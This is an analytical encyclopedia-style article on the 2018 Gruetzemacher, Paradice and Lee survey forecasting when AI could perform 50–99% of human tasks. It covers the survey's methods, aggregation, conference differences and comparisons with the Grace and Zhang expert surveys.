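# Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's 2018 survey of AI conference attendees on transformative AI

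## What the survey asked, and whom

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three artificial intelligence conferences about when AI could do the work that humans do for pay. Their best-known result is the median forecast, which gave a 50% chance that AI would be capable of 90% of human tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and a 50% chance that it would be capable of 99% of them within 50 years (by 2068). *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the journal version of the study, gives the same figures.

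By these forecasts, going from 90% of tasks in 2043 to 99% in 2068 takes as long as going from the 2018 level to 90%. A survey that asked only about the 99% level would not have produced the 2043 forecast.

Earlier researchers mostly asked about an endpoint. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists on when machines would show "intelligence at adult human level". Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, asked specialists in artificial general intelligence (AGI, the attempt to build a machine with general abilities like a person's) about milestones such as passing the Turing test and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could practise most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Walsh (2017) used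 their definition in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

Gruetzemacher objected to such targets in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda he wrote with a different team. He and his coauthors point out that there are no metrics for progress toward high-level machine intelligence, and that forecasters had put little effort into other kinds of advanced AI that could transform society. The second objection looks reasonable given Walsh's data. The AI experts in that sample gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, but on average they judged that 31 of 70 listed occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. If they were right, work would change a great deal long before high-level machine intelligence arrived.

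Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked about several levels of automation and called the whole range transformative AI. Their own definition of the term was AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. Holden Karnofsky had used the phrase in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and others had used it even more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four earlier definitions and found them all somewhat ambiguous.

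Respondents can estimate when machines will do a given percentage of work, but that percentage doesn't measure the effect on society, which is what "transformative" refers to. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tied the term to societal change. They proposed three levels of transformation, each centred on practically irreversible change, and used nuclear weapons, electricity and the industrial revolution to show how widely such changes can differ in scale. Other uses of "transformative AI" may not include the 50% threshold.

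### Five scenarios

The survey's unit of measurement was the human task, defined as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do", as quoted in Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023). Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee told respondents to distinguish tasks from jobs, giving the example that an AI system might be able to do 50% of a lawyer's typical tasks without replacing the lawyer entirely.

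This definition covers only tasks that existed in 2018, so new kinds of work invented later don't affect the percentage. "Unique" seems to mean that each distinct task counts once, however many people do it. If so, driving a truck and tuning a harpsichord would count equally, and half of all human tasks could be far from half of working hours or wages. The respondents had no list of tasks to count from, so most presumably answered from a general impression of "about half of what people do".

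The authors then distinguished two ways in which AI might cover the tasks. Narrow systems are many separate programs, each built for one task or class of tasks: one translates, another reads X-rays, another drives, and the question is how much they can do between them. A broadly capable system is a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of tasks. Crossing these with the percentages gave five scenarios:

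- narrow systems that can collectively do 50% of human tasks
- narrow systems that can collectively do 90%
- narrow systems that can collectively do 99%
- a broadly capable system that can do 90%
- a broadly capable system that can do 99%

For each scenario the respondents answered a fixed-probabilities question: in how many years would it be 10%, 50% and 90% likely?

The scenarios' definitions fix most of the order in which they can arrive. AI that can do 99% of tasks can also do 90%. If one algorithm can do 90% of tasks, then AI systems "collectively" can too, because that algorithm is one of them. A consistent respondent therefore never gives a broad scenario an earlier date than the narrow scenario with the same percentage. Only 99% by narrow systems and 90% by a single system could arrive in either order. Which of those a respondent expects first depends on whether they think it is harder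 to build a general machine or to write specialised programs for the difficult last tenth of human work.

Respondents saw the questions in order from the least demanding scenario to the most demanding. This probably helped them stay consistent, but it may also have anchored their answers. Someone who has just written "15 years" is likely to answer the next question by adding to 15 rather than starting from scratch.

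Neither "transformative AI" nor "AGI" appeared in the questions. Müller and Bostrom had similarly avoided existing terms in their questionnaire because such terms would associate it with particular groups or opinions. This concern applies fairly strongly to a survey that covers both a mainstream machine learning conference and a meeting devoted to human-level AI, because the two audiences would understand "AGI" very differently.

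In every scenario the AI has to perform "at or above the level of a typical human". This phrase has caused trouble before. One expert whom Müller and Bostrom approached replied that they could not say what a typical human is, though they did eventually answer. The difficulty is worse with tasks than with professions. A typical human cannot draft a merger agreement or set a broken wrist, so by that standard even a rather poor machine would pass. If the standard is a typical lawyer or surgeon, it is far higher. The second reading is surely more natural, but respondents had to infer it. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in a 2019 survey by specifying "the median human paid to do that task", as Our World in Data records.

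Besides answering questions about the five scenarios, respondents estimated what share of human tasks AI could already do and what share it could do in five and ten years. They also answered questions meant to test their calibration, which is whether people are right as often as their stated confidence implies. Finally, they estimated how long the growth in computing for AI would last and how much unlimited computing would speed up research.

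### Feasible, adopted, displaced

The question about 99% of tasks ends with the instruction "Think feasibility." Katja Grace's team, which ran the best-known series of AI forecasting surveys, had used a more explicit instruction in 2016: "Think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a page that its maintainers have kept updating, quotes this wording.

A task becomes feasible for AI when somebody could build a system that does it well enough, whether or not anyone then uses the system. The system may cost more than the worker does, and Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee set no condition about cost. A regulator may forbid it, or customers may want a person. Even where firms do adopt it, the number of jobs need not fall in proportion. If a machine takes over half of a lawyer's work, the lawyer might take on twice as many clients, or the firm might lay off half its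 lawyers. The survey provides no evidence about which is more likely.

Walsh asked which occupations were at risk of automation, but noted that predicting employment would also require knowing about economic growth from higher productivity, the new occupations that technology creates, globalization, demographics and retirement, "and much else". Walsh considered it an open question whether the net effect would be a gain or a loss of jobs.

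A date from the 2018 survey is best read as the earliest that the corresponding change in working life could happen, if the respondents were right about the technology. Adoption could follow soon after that date or decades later.

### Who answered

The researchers approached attendees at two large conferences in Stockholm in July 2018, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). In August they did the same in Prague at HLAI, a joint conference on human-level AI that included the annual Artificial General Intelligence conference. They ended up with 406 addresses and received 203 responses from them. Of these, 164 were complete, with 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague.

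Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee say they selected attendees at random but do not explain how. Drawing names from a registration list would give every attendee a known chance of inclusion, while approaching people in a hallway would favour those who happened to be there and looked approachable, and would be random only in the everyday sense. The completion rates do not show how representative the sample is, because they are based on the number of addresses collected and so exclude anyone who refused in person without giving one. The analysis includes only seven women, too few to say much about whether their forecasts differed from men's.

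Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee report 286 addresses from the Stockholm conferences and 120 from Prague, with completion rates of 37.5% and 50.6%, but these figures cannot all be right.

| | Complete responses | Addresses reported | Rate those addresses give | Rate reported | Addresses that fit the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML and IJCAI | 119 | 286 | 41.6% | 37.5% | 317 |
| HLAI conference | 45 | 120 | 37.5% | 50.6% | 89 |
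| Both | 164 | 406 | 40.4% | | 406 |

Working backwards from the rates gives a neat answer. Only one whole number of addresses turns 119 complete responses into 37.5% after rounding, and that number is 317. Only one turns 45 into 50.6%, and that is 89. Add 317 and 89 and the result is 406, exactly the reported total. This is a reconstruction, and the slip could in principle lie somewhere else, but two wrong rates would be very unlikely to produce the right total by accident. Most likely the rates and the total are correct and the split of the addresses is wrong. (45 out of 120 also happens to be 37.5%, the rate reported for the other group. That may or may not have something to do with the mix-up.)

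The discrepancy has some bearing on the results because it reverses which group was more willing to take part. Based on the reported addresses, people in Stockholm were slightly more likely to finish the survey, but based on the reconstructed ones, people at the HLAI conference were more likely to, by 51% to 38%. The second pattern also appeared in Müller and Bostrom's poll of four groups, in which 65% of the participants from AGI conferences replied, compared with 31% overall. Walsh noted this and added that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect high-level machine intelligence early.

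In the 2018 survey, the Prague attendees made up 27% of the complete responses, and they expected every scenario sooner than the others did. A pooled median from these 164 people therefore depends partly on how many respondents the researchers happened to recruit in each city. It does not estimate the opinion of AI researchers in general, because people who would travel to a meeting on human-level AI were surely much less than a quarter of all AI researchers in 2018.

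### From "transformative AI" to "extreme labor displacement"

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee posted the study as a preprint, *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, in January 2019, and added an analysis of the respondents' calibration in a July 2019 revision. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, Gruetzemacher (2020) treated the survey as one forecasting technique among several, alongside interviews, the statistical study of publications, and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of one another's views in between. Gruetzemacher writes in the abstract that the survey gave insights into the limits of existing methods in "future of work" research, the field that tries to predict how automation will change employment.

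*Forecasting extreme labor displacement: A survey of AI practitioners*, the peer-reviewed article, appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in December 2020. Most of its headline numbers match those in the July 2019 preprint, apart from some rounding (the median share of tasks that AI could already do went from 21.5% to 22%). The exception is the median forecast for a 10% chance of automating 99% of tasks, which is 15 years in the journal abstract, while the preprint gives 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broadly capable one.

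The wording changed more than the numbers between the preprint and the later version. "Experts" became "practitioners", which seems an improvement, because attending a machine learning conference is good evidence that someone works with AI but weak evidence that they can forecast its progress.

"Extreme labor displacement" is harder to defend. In the article's highlights, Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a forecast for AI that can do 90% of human tasks as a forecast of "90% labor displacement from AI". But the respondents had answered a question about capability and been told to think about feasibility. Some may well have believed that 90% of tasks would be automatable in 25 years and that most people would still have jobs. The article's keywords include "Technological Unemployment", which is even further from what the respondents said. The researchers had written in the July 2019 preprint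 that the study, by design, leads to no conclusions about economic impact.

However, "labor-displacing AI" in the abstract can mean AI that is capable of displacing labor, just as an armor-piercing shell is one that could pierce armor, whether or not anybody fires it. The mismatch between displacement and capability also predates the new title. The original definition of transformative AI was already about replacing humans in half of economically useful work, while the questions were about what AI would be able to do.

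How much the mismatch matters depends on the scenario. If narrow systems, each built for its own job, came to cover 90% of the tasks that people did for pay in 2018, people could move into the remaining tenth and into new kinds of work, as they did when machines took over most farm labor. The narrow systems would not automatically be able to do that work. A single system that can do 99% of human tasks probably would, because whatever lets it learn nearly all existing tasks should let it learn most new ones. "Extreme labor displacement" is therefore a fair guess at the consequence of the 99% scenario, at least if the system is cheap. For narrow systems that cover 50% or 90% of tasks, it is a claim about the economy that the survey did not test.

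## How the answers became forecasts, and how the conferences differed

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers about a scenario (the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance), which gave a probability for every year in between. They combined the curves by taking the median probability for each year.

### From three answers to a curve

The curves are gamma distributions, which statisticians often use for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero years and can have a long tail to the right. That suits these forecasts because the AI in question cannot arrive before the survey but might take centuries.

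Two parameters fix the curve. The scale, θ, stretches it along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles every date. The shape, k, determines how widely the dates spread relative to their middle. When k is 3, the probability that the event has happened by year t is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-x}\left(1 + x + \tfrac{x^2}{2}\right), \quad x = t/\theta$$

Suppose someone answers 10, 25 and 50 years, which are the median responses for narrow systems that can do 90% of tasks. The fitting procedure chooses k and θ to minimize the sum of the squares of F(10) − 0.1, F(25) − 0.5 and F(50) − 0.9. A shape k of 3 and a scale θ of about 9.35 fit very well, giving 9.4% at 10 years, 50.0% at 25 and 90.2% at 50.

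The answers 30, 50 and 100, which are the median responses for a broadly capable system and 99% of tasks, fit less well. A gamma curve that passes through the first two points reaches 90% at about year 77, far too early. One that passes through the last two has already reached 10% at about year 20. There are three points to hit and only two parameters to adjust, so in general no gamma curve will hit them all. The least-squares compromise has a shape of about 5 and a scale of about 11.1, and it gives 14% at 30 years, 47% at 50 and 95% at 100. In effect it changes the person's answers to 27, 52 and 89 years. (This assumes that the errors are differences in probability, as in the work of Katja Grace's team, which the researchers cite for the method.)

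In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined this procedure using data from the 2023 edition of the Grace survey. The typical gamma fit was acceptable, but some were very bad. When the curve could not match all three points, it tended to match two and badly miss the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

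Adamczewski blames the squared error for this. It treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere, although going from 94% to 99% (from odds of about 16 to 1 to odds of 99 to 1) is a much larger change of mind than going from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, but prefers flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

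Adamczewski tried the log loss, the flexible curves and several other standard distributions, and the combined forecast hardly changed. This is probably because most of the individual fits were good enough, though Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the effect was so small. The 2018 sample was much smaller, so bad fits could matter more there, but the survey's results allow a rough check of whether they do.

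Another limitation is that every gamma curve approaches 100%, whatever loss function is used to fit it. The fitted curve therefore cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will never do 99% of human tasks.

### From many curves to one

The table below illustrates median aggregation with three people. B is the respondent who answered 10, 25 and 50 years, and A and C are invented. Each entry is the probability on that person's curve for that year.

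| | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 59% | 76% | 90% |
| B | 9% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 7% | 21% | 50% |
| Median | 9% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 62% | 80% |

The median matches B's curve at first and then A's, because the two curves cross somewhere between years 25 and 50. It doesn't depend on how far away the outer curves are. If C thought the event impossible and put 0% in every column, the median would stay the same, while the average at year 100 would fall from 80% to 63%.

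The median in this example starts below the average and ends above it. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone checked in the 2023 data. Taking the median therefore produces a more confident forecast than averaging the same opinions, with the probability concentrated in fewer years.

Whether that confidence is justified depends on the experts. Hora, Fransen and colleagues proposed the method in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) and proved that it is better calibrated than averaging probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated. AI researchers read the same papers and talk at the same conferences, so they are hardly independent, and nobody knows how well calibrated they are about events decades away. Adamczewski also prefers the median, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement and chose it mainly for convenience.

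Taking the median probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability, so the gamma fits can be checked against the survey responses. If every fitted curve passed exactly through its three points, the median aggregate forecast would match the median responses at 10%, 50% and 90%, provided both included the same people. Any difference comes mostly from the fitting.

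### The five forecasts

| Years from 2018 | Median response: 10% | 50% | 90% | Median aggregate: 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 3.4 | 11.6 | 28.4 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 | 10.2 | 24.8 | 49.4 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 16.1 | 33.2 | 59.5 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 | 22.1 | 50.4 | 96.6 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 30 | 50 | 100 | 28.3 | 56.5 | 99.1 |

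The two halves of the table differ by less than three years in 14 of the 15 cases, so the gamma fits probably did little harm here either. The exception is the 50% forecast for a broadly capable system that can do 99% of tasks, where the median response is 50 years and the aggregate is 56.5. People like round numbers, and many answers of exactly 50 years would explain why the median responses for the two 99% scenarios are identical. The fitted curves spread those answers out and put the broad system about six years later.

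The respondents expected one broad system to be able to do 90% of human work in about 33 years, and many narrow systems together to be able to do 99% in about 50. They seem to have thought that automating the last tenth of human work would be harder than making a single system general. At the 90% level, requiring a single algorithm adds only about eight years to the forecast.

The means of the raw answers are much later than the medians. For the 99% broad scenario, the mean answer for a 50% chance is 106 years, more than twice the median of 50. A few very late answers can cause a gap this large. If nine people say 50 years and one says 600, the median is 50 and the mean is 105.

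Some of the means are also in an impossible order. The mean forecast for a 50% chance of automating 90% of tasks is 65 years for narrow systems but 61 for a broad one, even though a broad system would also satisfy the narrow scenario. In a sample of about 150, a single answer of 4,000 years adds roughly 27 years to the mean, so one person whose answer was counted for only one of the scenarios could have caused the reversal. The means are good evidence that the answers were skewed, but they are not much use as forecasts.

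The journal abstract gives 15 years for a 10% chance of automating 99% of tasks, while the table above gives 25 and 30. The abstract's figure may be a copying error. In the preprint's row of 10% medians, the figure for narrow systems automating 90% of tasks (10 years) is next to the figure for a broad system automating 90% of tasks (15 years). Gruetzemacher and colleagues give 10 and 15 years in the abstract, but for 90% and 99% of tasks. If they miscopied the figures, the abstract makes the most extreme scenarios look 10 to 15 years closer than the respondents thought.

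### People who answered "never"

The form had no "never" option, so some respondents entered enormous numbers instead, and a few explained in the comments that they meant the scenario would not happen or was impossible. The researchers treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never", following the limit used by Müller and Bostrom. Of the 164 respondents, 15 counted as "never" for the 99% scenarios, 8 for a broad system that can do 90% of tasks, 6 for narrow systems that can do 90%, and 5 for narrow systems that can do 50%.

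Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee discarded these answers because they "could not be analyzed numerically". That is true for a mean, and for fitting a gamma curve. But a median needs only the order of the answers, and "never" comes after every date. With the 15 people left out, the median of the remaining 149 is the 75th answer. With them counted as infinitely late, it would lie between the 82nd and 83rd. (This ignores the seven other surveys that had blank or misordered answers for at least one scenario.)

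Leaving them out therefore makes the forecasts earlier than the respondents' views warrant, though probably only a little for the 50% date. The raw median for the 99% scenarios might not have changed at all if enough people had answered exactly 50. Still, it is odd to ask people whether and when something will happen and then drop the 9% who most doubt it will.

The rule may also have applied to people who did not mean "never". Someone very unsure could give 99% automation a 10% chance within 60 years and still put the 90% date at 10,000 years.

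The researchers drew a 95% confidence band around each aggregate curve by resampling the respondents 10,000 times. The band shows how much the median might shift with a different sample from the same population, not how much respondents disagree. With enough respondents, it would become very narrow even if their forecasts ranged from five years to five thousand. Adamczewski makes the same point about similar bands in the Grace surveys and prefers to shade the region that holds the middle half of the individual curves.

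### Prague against Stockholm

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee ran a regression for each scenario to find out who expected AI sooner. The two outcomes in each regression were the logarithm of the respondent's 50% answer and, as a measure of uncertainty, the logarithm of the gap between the 90% and 10% answers. The predictors were occupational role (student, academic, researcher, engineer, executive or founder), region of residence, gender and conference. The researchers left out seven respondents in jobs such as sales, human resources and journalism.

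Taking logarithms keeps a few huge answers from dominating, and a difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio of years. For a broad system and 99% of tasks, the coefficient for attending the HLAI conference is −0.774. If the logarithms are natural, people at HLAI in Prague gave a little under half as many years as otherwise similar people in Stockholm, since $e^{-0.774}$ is about 0.46.

| | Years to a 50% chance, Prague ÷ Stockholm | p | Gap between 10% and 90% answers, Prague ÷ Stockholm | p |
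|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 0.69 | 0.061 | 0.59 | 0.043 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 0.50 | <0.001 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 0.54 | 0.002 | 0.54 | 0.019 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 0.46 | <0.001 | 0.47 | 0.005 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conferences did not really differ. The ratios are fairly imprecise. For narrow systems and 90% of tasks, the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the ratio from about 0.33 to 0.78.

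The journal version lets us check that the logarithms are natural. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report there that the HLAI attendees' median for a 50% chance of automating 90% of tasks was 15 years. With natural logarithms, the ratio is 0.51 and the Stockholm figure is about 29 years, which is compatible with the median of 25 for all respondents. With base-10 logarithms, the ratio would be 0.21 and the Stockholm figure about 71 years, which is incompatible with that median.

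In the preprint's abstract, the researchers overstate the effect of the conference by calling it statistically significant for "all forecasts". For the 50% scenario, the p-value for the date is 0.061, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 and meets only the looser threshold of 0.1 that they also marked in their table. Their journal abstract describes the data more accurately, reporting that attendees of the different conferences made similar forecasts for the coming decade but differed on the more extreme scenarios.

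They also concluded that the HLAI attendees were less uncertain, but expecting everything sooner would by itself narrow the gap between a person's answers. Someone who halves all three answers, from 30, 50 and 100 years to 15, 25 and 50, also halves the gap between the first and the last. In the three lower rows of the table, the gap shrinks by almost exactly the same factor as the date. The smaller gap in those scenarios is therefore what one would expect from people who thought everything would happen twice as fast, and is not a sign that they were surer of their timing. In the two upper rows, the gap shrinks somewhat more than the date, but the estimates are too rough to support a firm conclusion.

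The regression method, called "seemingly unrelated regressions", estimates several equations together. This can gain precision when the equations' errors are correlated, as they surely are here, but only if the equations have different predictors. The equations for the date and the gap have identical predictors, so the method gives the same coefficients as ordinary least squares applied to each equation separately. Readers can therefore treat the results as ordinary regressions.

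Role, region and gender explain little. Across the five scenarios and two outcomes, four of the 90 coefficients for these characteristics have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce four or five. Conference is the only predictor that clearly stands out, with p-values below 0.05 for nine of its ten coefficients.

Even so, the full set of predictors explains only 6% to 16% of the variation in the logged 50% dates. (The values for the two 99% scenarios are identical to four decimal places, so one is probably a copying error.) Most of the disagreement was among people of the same profession at the same conference. In their introduction, the researchers call an aggregate of expert forecasts "actionable" only when the experts agree or converge. By that standard, their forecasts for 90% and 99% of tasks aren't actionable.

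### Optimists or specialists?

AI Impacts offers two explanations for a similar gap in earlier surveys, which may also explain why the people in Prague expected everything sooner. One is that a person who thinks human-level AI is 20 years away is more likely to work on it than one who thinks it is 200 years away. Those who do work on it may also underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people generally do. The other explanation is that people who work on general AI know most about it, so their forecasts deserve more weight.

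The results for narrow systems seem at first to suggest that optimism caused the gap. If special knowledge of general AI had caused it, the two groups should have roughly agreed about narrow systems, which people at a machine learning conference build professionally. Yet for 90% of tasks, the ratio is about one half for both narrow systems and a broad one.

However, the definitions weaken this argument. A broad system also counts toward the narrow scenario, so an early forecast for general AI makes the narrow forecast earlier too. This effect should be weakest for 50% of tasks, which narrow programs could plausibly reach well before any general system, and the gap between the conferences is smallest there. The pattern fits a disagreement about general AI in particular, but it doesn't show whether the people in Prague held their views before they entered the field or acquired them by working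 in it.

Experts in many fields also have a poor record of forecasting their own field, according to research cited by Our World in Data. They can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for 50 years, and the brothers flew two years later.

Selection almost certainly explains some of the gap, because few people who think human-level AI is hopeless would travel to a conference on it. Superior knowledge may also explain some of it, but the survey contains no evidence that it does. It would therefore be a mistake to replace the pooled forecast of 25 years for 90% of tasks with the HLAI attendees' 15 on the grounds that they know more. Their date, 2033, has not yet come, and even if it proves accurate, that would not show greater knowledge, because habitual optimists would also be right if progress were unusually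 fast.

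## Comparison with the Grace surveys and other expert surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and received 352, 738 and 2,778 responses respectively. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the later two and was published in a journal in October 2025.

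Researchers who sample authors have a complete list of the people they want to hear from, which researchers who approach people at a conference lack. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors in 2016, so they knew that 21% had responded and could look up the rest. Those who didn't respond had somewhat more citations and more years in the field, but came from much the same regions. Nobody can make this comparison for the 2018 survey, because it has no such list.

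### Every task or every occupation

The Grace surveys asked about two endpoints: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues report dates far apart for a 50% chance of each.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
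|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers assigned people to the two questions at random, so a gap this large in all three surveys almost certainly comes from the questions rather than from differences between the two groups.

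If the two events are really the same, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people give different answers when the same question is worded differently. But the questions differed in other ways too. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could matter a little but seems unlikely to add 70 years. Before the FAOL question, respondents also said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They probably still had that occupation in mind when answering about all jobs, while "every task" may have made people think of more ordinary work.

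80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers charity's review of expert forecasts, suggests that respondents may have pictured a world where machines are better at every task but people still work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood. Both definitions told them to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, but some may have overlooked this. The review also suggests that respondents weren't thinking carefully, and there is some evidence for this. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median answer for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for the occupation expected to be automated late, but 90 years for all occupations. Some people must have expected machines to take over every job before they took over that one.

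Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) into one forecast, with a 50% chance by 2073, and found that others had reported the HLMI dates far more widely than the FAOL dates. The 2047 date sometimes quoted as the view of AI researchers is the HLMI answer, the earlier of the two.

### An easier target with a later date

The 2018 survey asked about tasks, so HLMI is the closer match for its 99% scenarios.

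| | Grace survey, 2016 | Gruetzemacher survey, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Machines can do every task | AI can do 99% of human tasks, as many narrow systems or as one broad system |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | At or above the level of a typical human, at any cost |
| Sample | 352 authors from two machine learning conferences | 164 attendees of three AI conferences |
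| Question form | Half fixed-probabilities, half fixed-years | Fixed-probabilities only |
| Aggregation | Mean of the fitted curves | Median of the fitted curves |
| Years to a 50% chance | 45 | 50 (narrow), 56 (broad) |

This is odd because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do 99% of them at a typical human's level, so the 2018 date should be earlier. Grace's team had deliberately set a more demanding standard than Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", and expected less demanding definitions to produce earlier dates.

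The 2018 bar may have been higher in two respects, though. The question, as Our World in Data quotes it, has no instruction to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage. A respondent who thought such tasks made up more than 1% of the total should have answered "never". It also has no instruction to assume that science will continue undisturbed. Both omissions would push the dates later, by an unknown amount.

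The requirement for a single algorithm explains very little of the gap with the HLMI forecast. It adds about six years to the aggregate forecast and none to the median response, and the forecast for the narrow scenario, which has no such requirement, is still later than the one for HLMI.

The method of aggregation doesn't explain the discrepancy either. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 2016 data by taking the median of each parameter of the fitted curves, a method similar but not identical to the one used in 2018. This moved the 50% date from 2061 to 2058, which makes the discrepancy slightly larger. It moved the 10% date much more, from about 2025 to 2032.

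The form of the question makes Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's later date harder to explain, because they used only the fixed-probabilities form, which produces earlier dates than the fixed-years form. A fixed-years question asks how likely an event is within, say, 40 years, and a consistent person's answers to the two forms would agree. But in the 2016 Grace survey, the median fixed-probabilities answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years, while the median fixed-years answer for the chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years and the fixed-years group after 34. Nobody knows why the answers differ or which form gives better forecasts.

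They seem to have underestimated the effect of framing. They wrote that "no statistical analysis" supported the 2016 conclusion about it, but a regression in the supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* does support a difference between the two forms of the question (p = 0.044). Its coefficient implies that timelines in the fixed-probabilities answers were about 29% shorter.

To compare like with like, one can set the raw fixed-probabilities medians side by side.

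| Years to each probability | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, every task (HLMI) | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| 2018, 99% of tasks, narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 2018, 99% of tasks, broad | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| 2016, every occupation (FAOL) | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| 2023, every task (HLMI) | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 2023, every occupation (FAOL) | 40 | 70 | 100 |

With the same aggregation and question form, the 2018 respondents' 50% forecast is 50 years, compared with 40 years in 2016. Some of that difference could be chance. Judging from the standard errors in the two surveys' regressions, the ratio of the two forecasts has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.9 to 1.8, assuming that about 125 people answered the HLMI question in this form in 2016. The 10% forecasts differ more, at 15 years in 2016 and 25 or 30 in 2018, and chance is a less plausible explanation for that difference. The 90% forecasts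 hardly differ.

The ascending order of the 2018 questions could produce this pattern. The median answer for a 10% chance of automating 90% of tasks was 10 years, so a consistent person who gave that answer could not give less than 10 years for 99%. The 2016 respondents had no such floor. The floor would raise the early dates most, while the late ones might stay at 100 years because that is a natural number to write down. The survey offers no direct test, since everyone saw the questions in the same order. Even if order did matter, the later dates would not necessarily be less accurate, because thinking about the first 90% of human work may help respondents notice how hard the rest would be.

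The samples also differ, but the best-documented difference does not explain why the 2018 forecast is later. The HLAI attendees gave timelines about half as long as the other respondents did, so the forecast would be even later without them. Excluding respondents who answered "never" also made the forecast earlier.

Regional differences are harder to assess because the 2018 survey recorded where people lived, not where they had studied. In the 2016 Grace survey, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those with degrees from North America in 74, so a sample with fewer people educated in Asia would tend to give later dates. In the 2018 survey's regressions, people living in Asia gave dates one and a half to nearly two times as far away as people living in North America, the reverse of the Grace pattern, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test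 that difference.

### The 90% forecasts and Zhang's survey

Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two 2018 conferences, mostly in September and October 2019, and analysed forecasts from 296 of them. One conference was ICML, where Gruetzemacher's team had recruited attendees in 2018. Zhang's team also used the abbreviation HLMI, but for "human-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do each one. The tasks came from O*NET, a database of what people do in each occupation. This survey is therefore most comparable to the 2018 survey's scenario in which narrow systems can do 90% of tasks.

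At first sight the two disagree by 17 years, since Zhang's respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060 and Gruetzemacher's by 2043. Much of this is due to the form of the question. Half of Zhang's respondents had fixed-years questions, and Our World in Data gives 2070 for that half and 2050 for the other. (Zhang and colleagues write that the fixed-probabilities form made timelines 57% shorter. Their coefficient of −0.570 is on a logarithmic scale, so the answers were 57% as long, or 43% shorter.)

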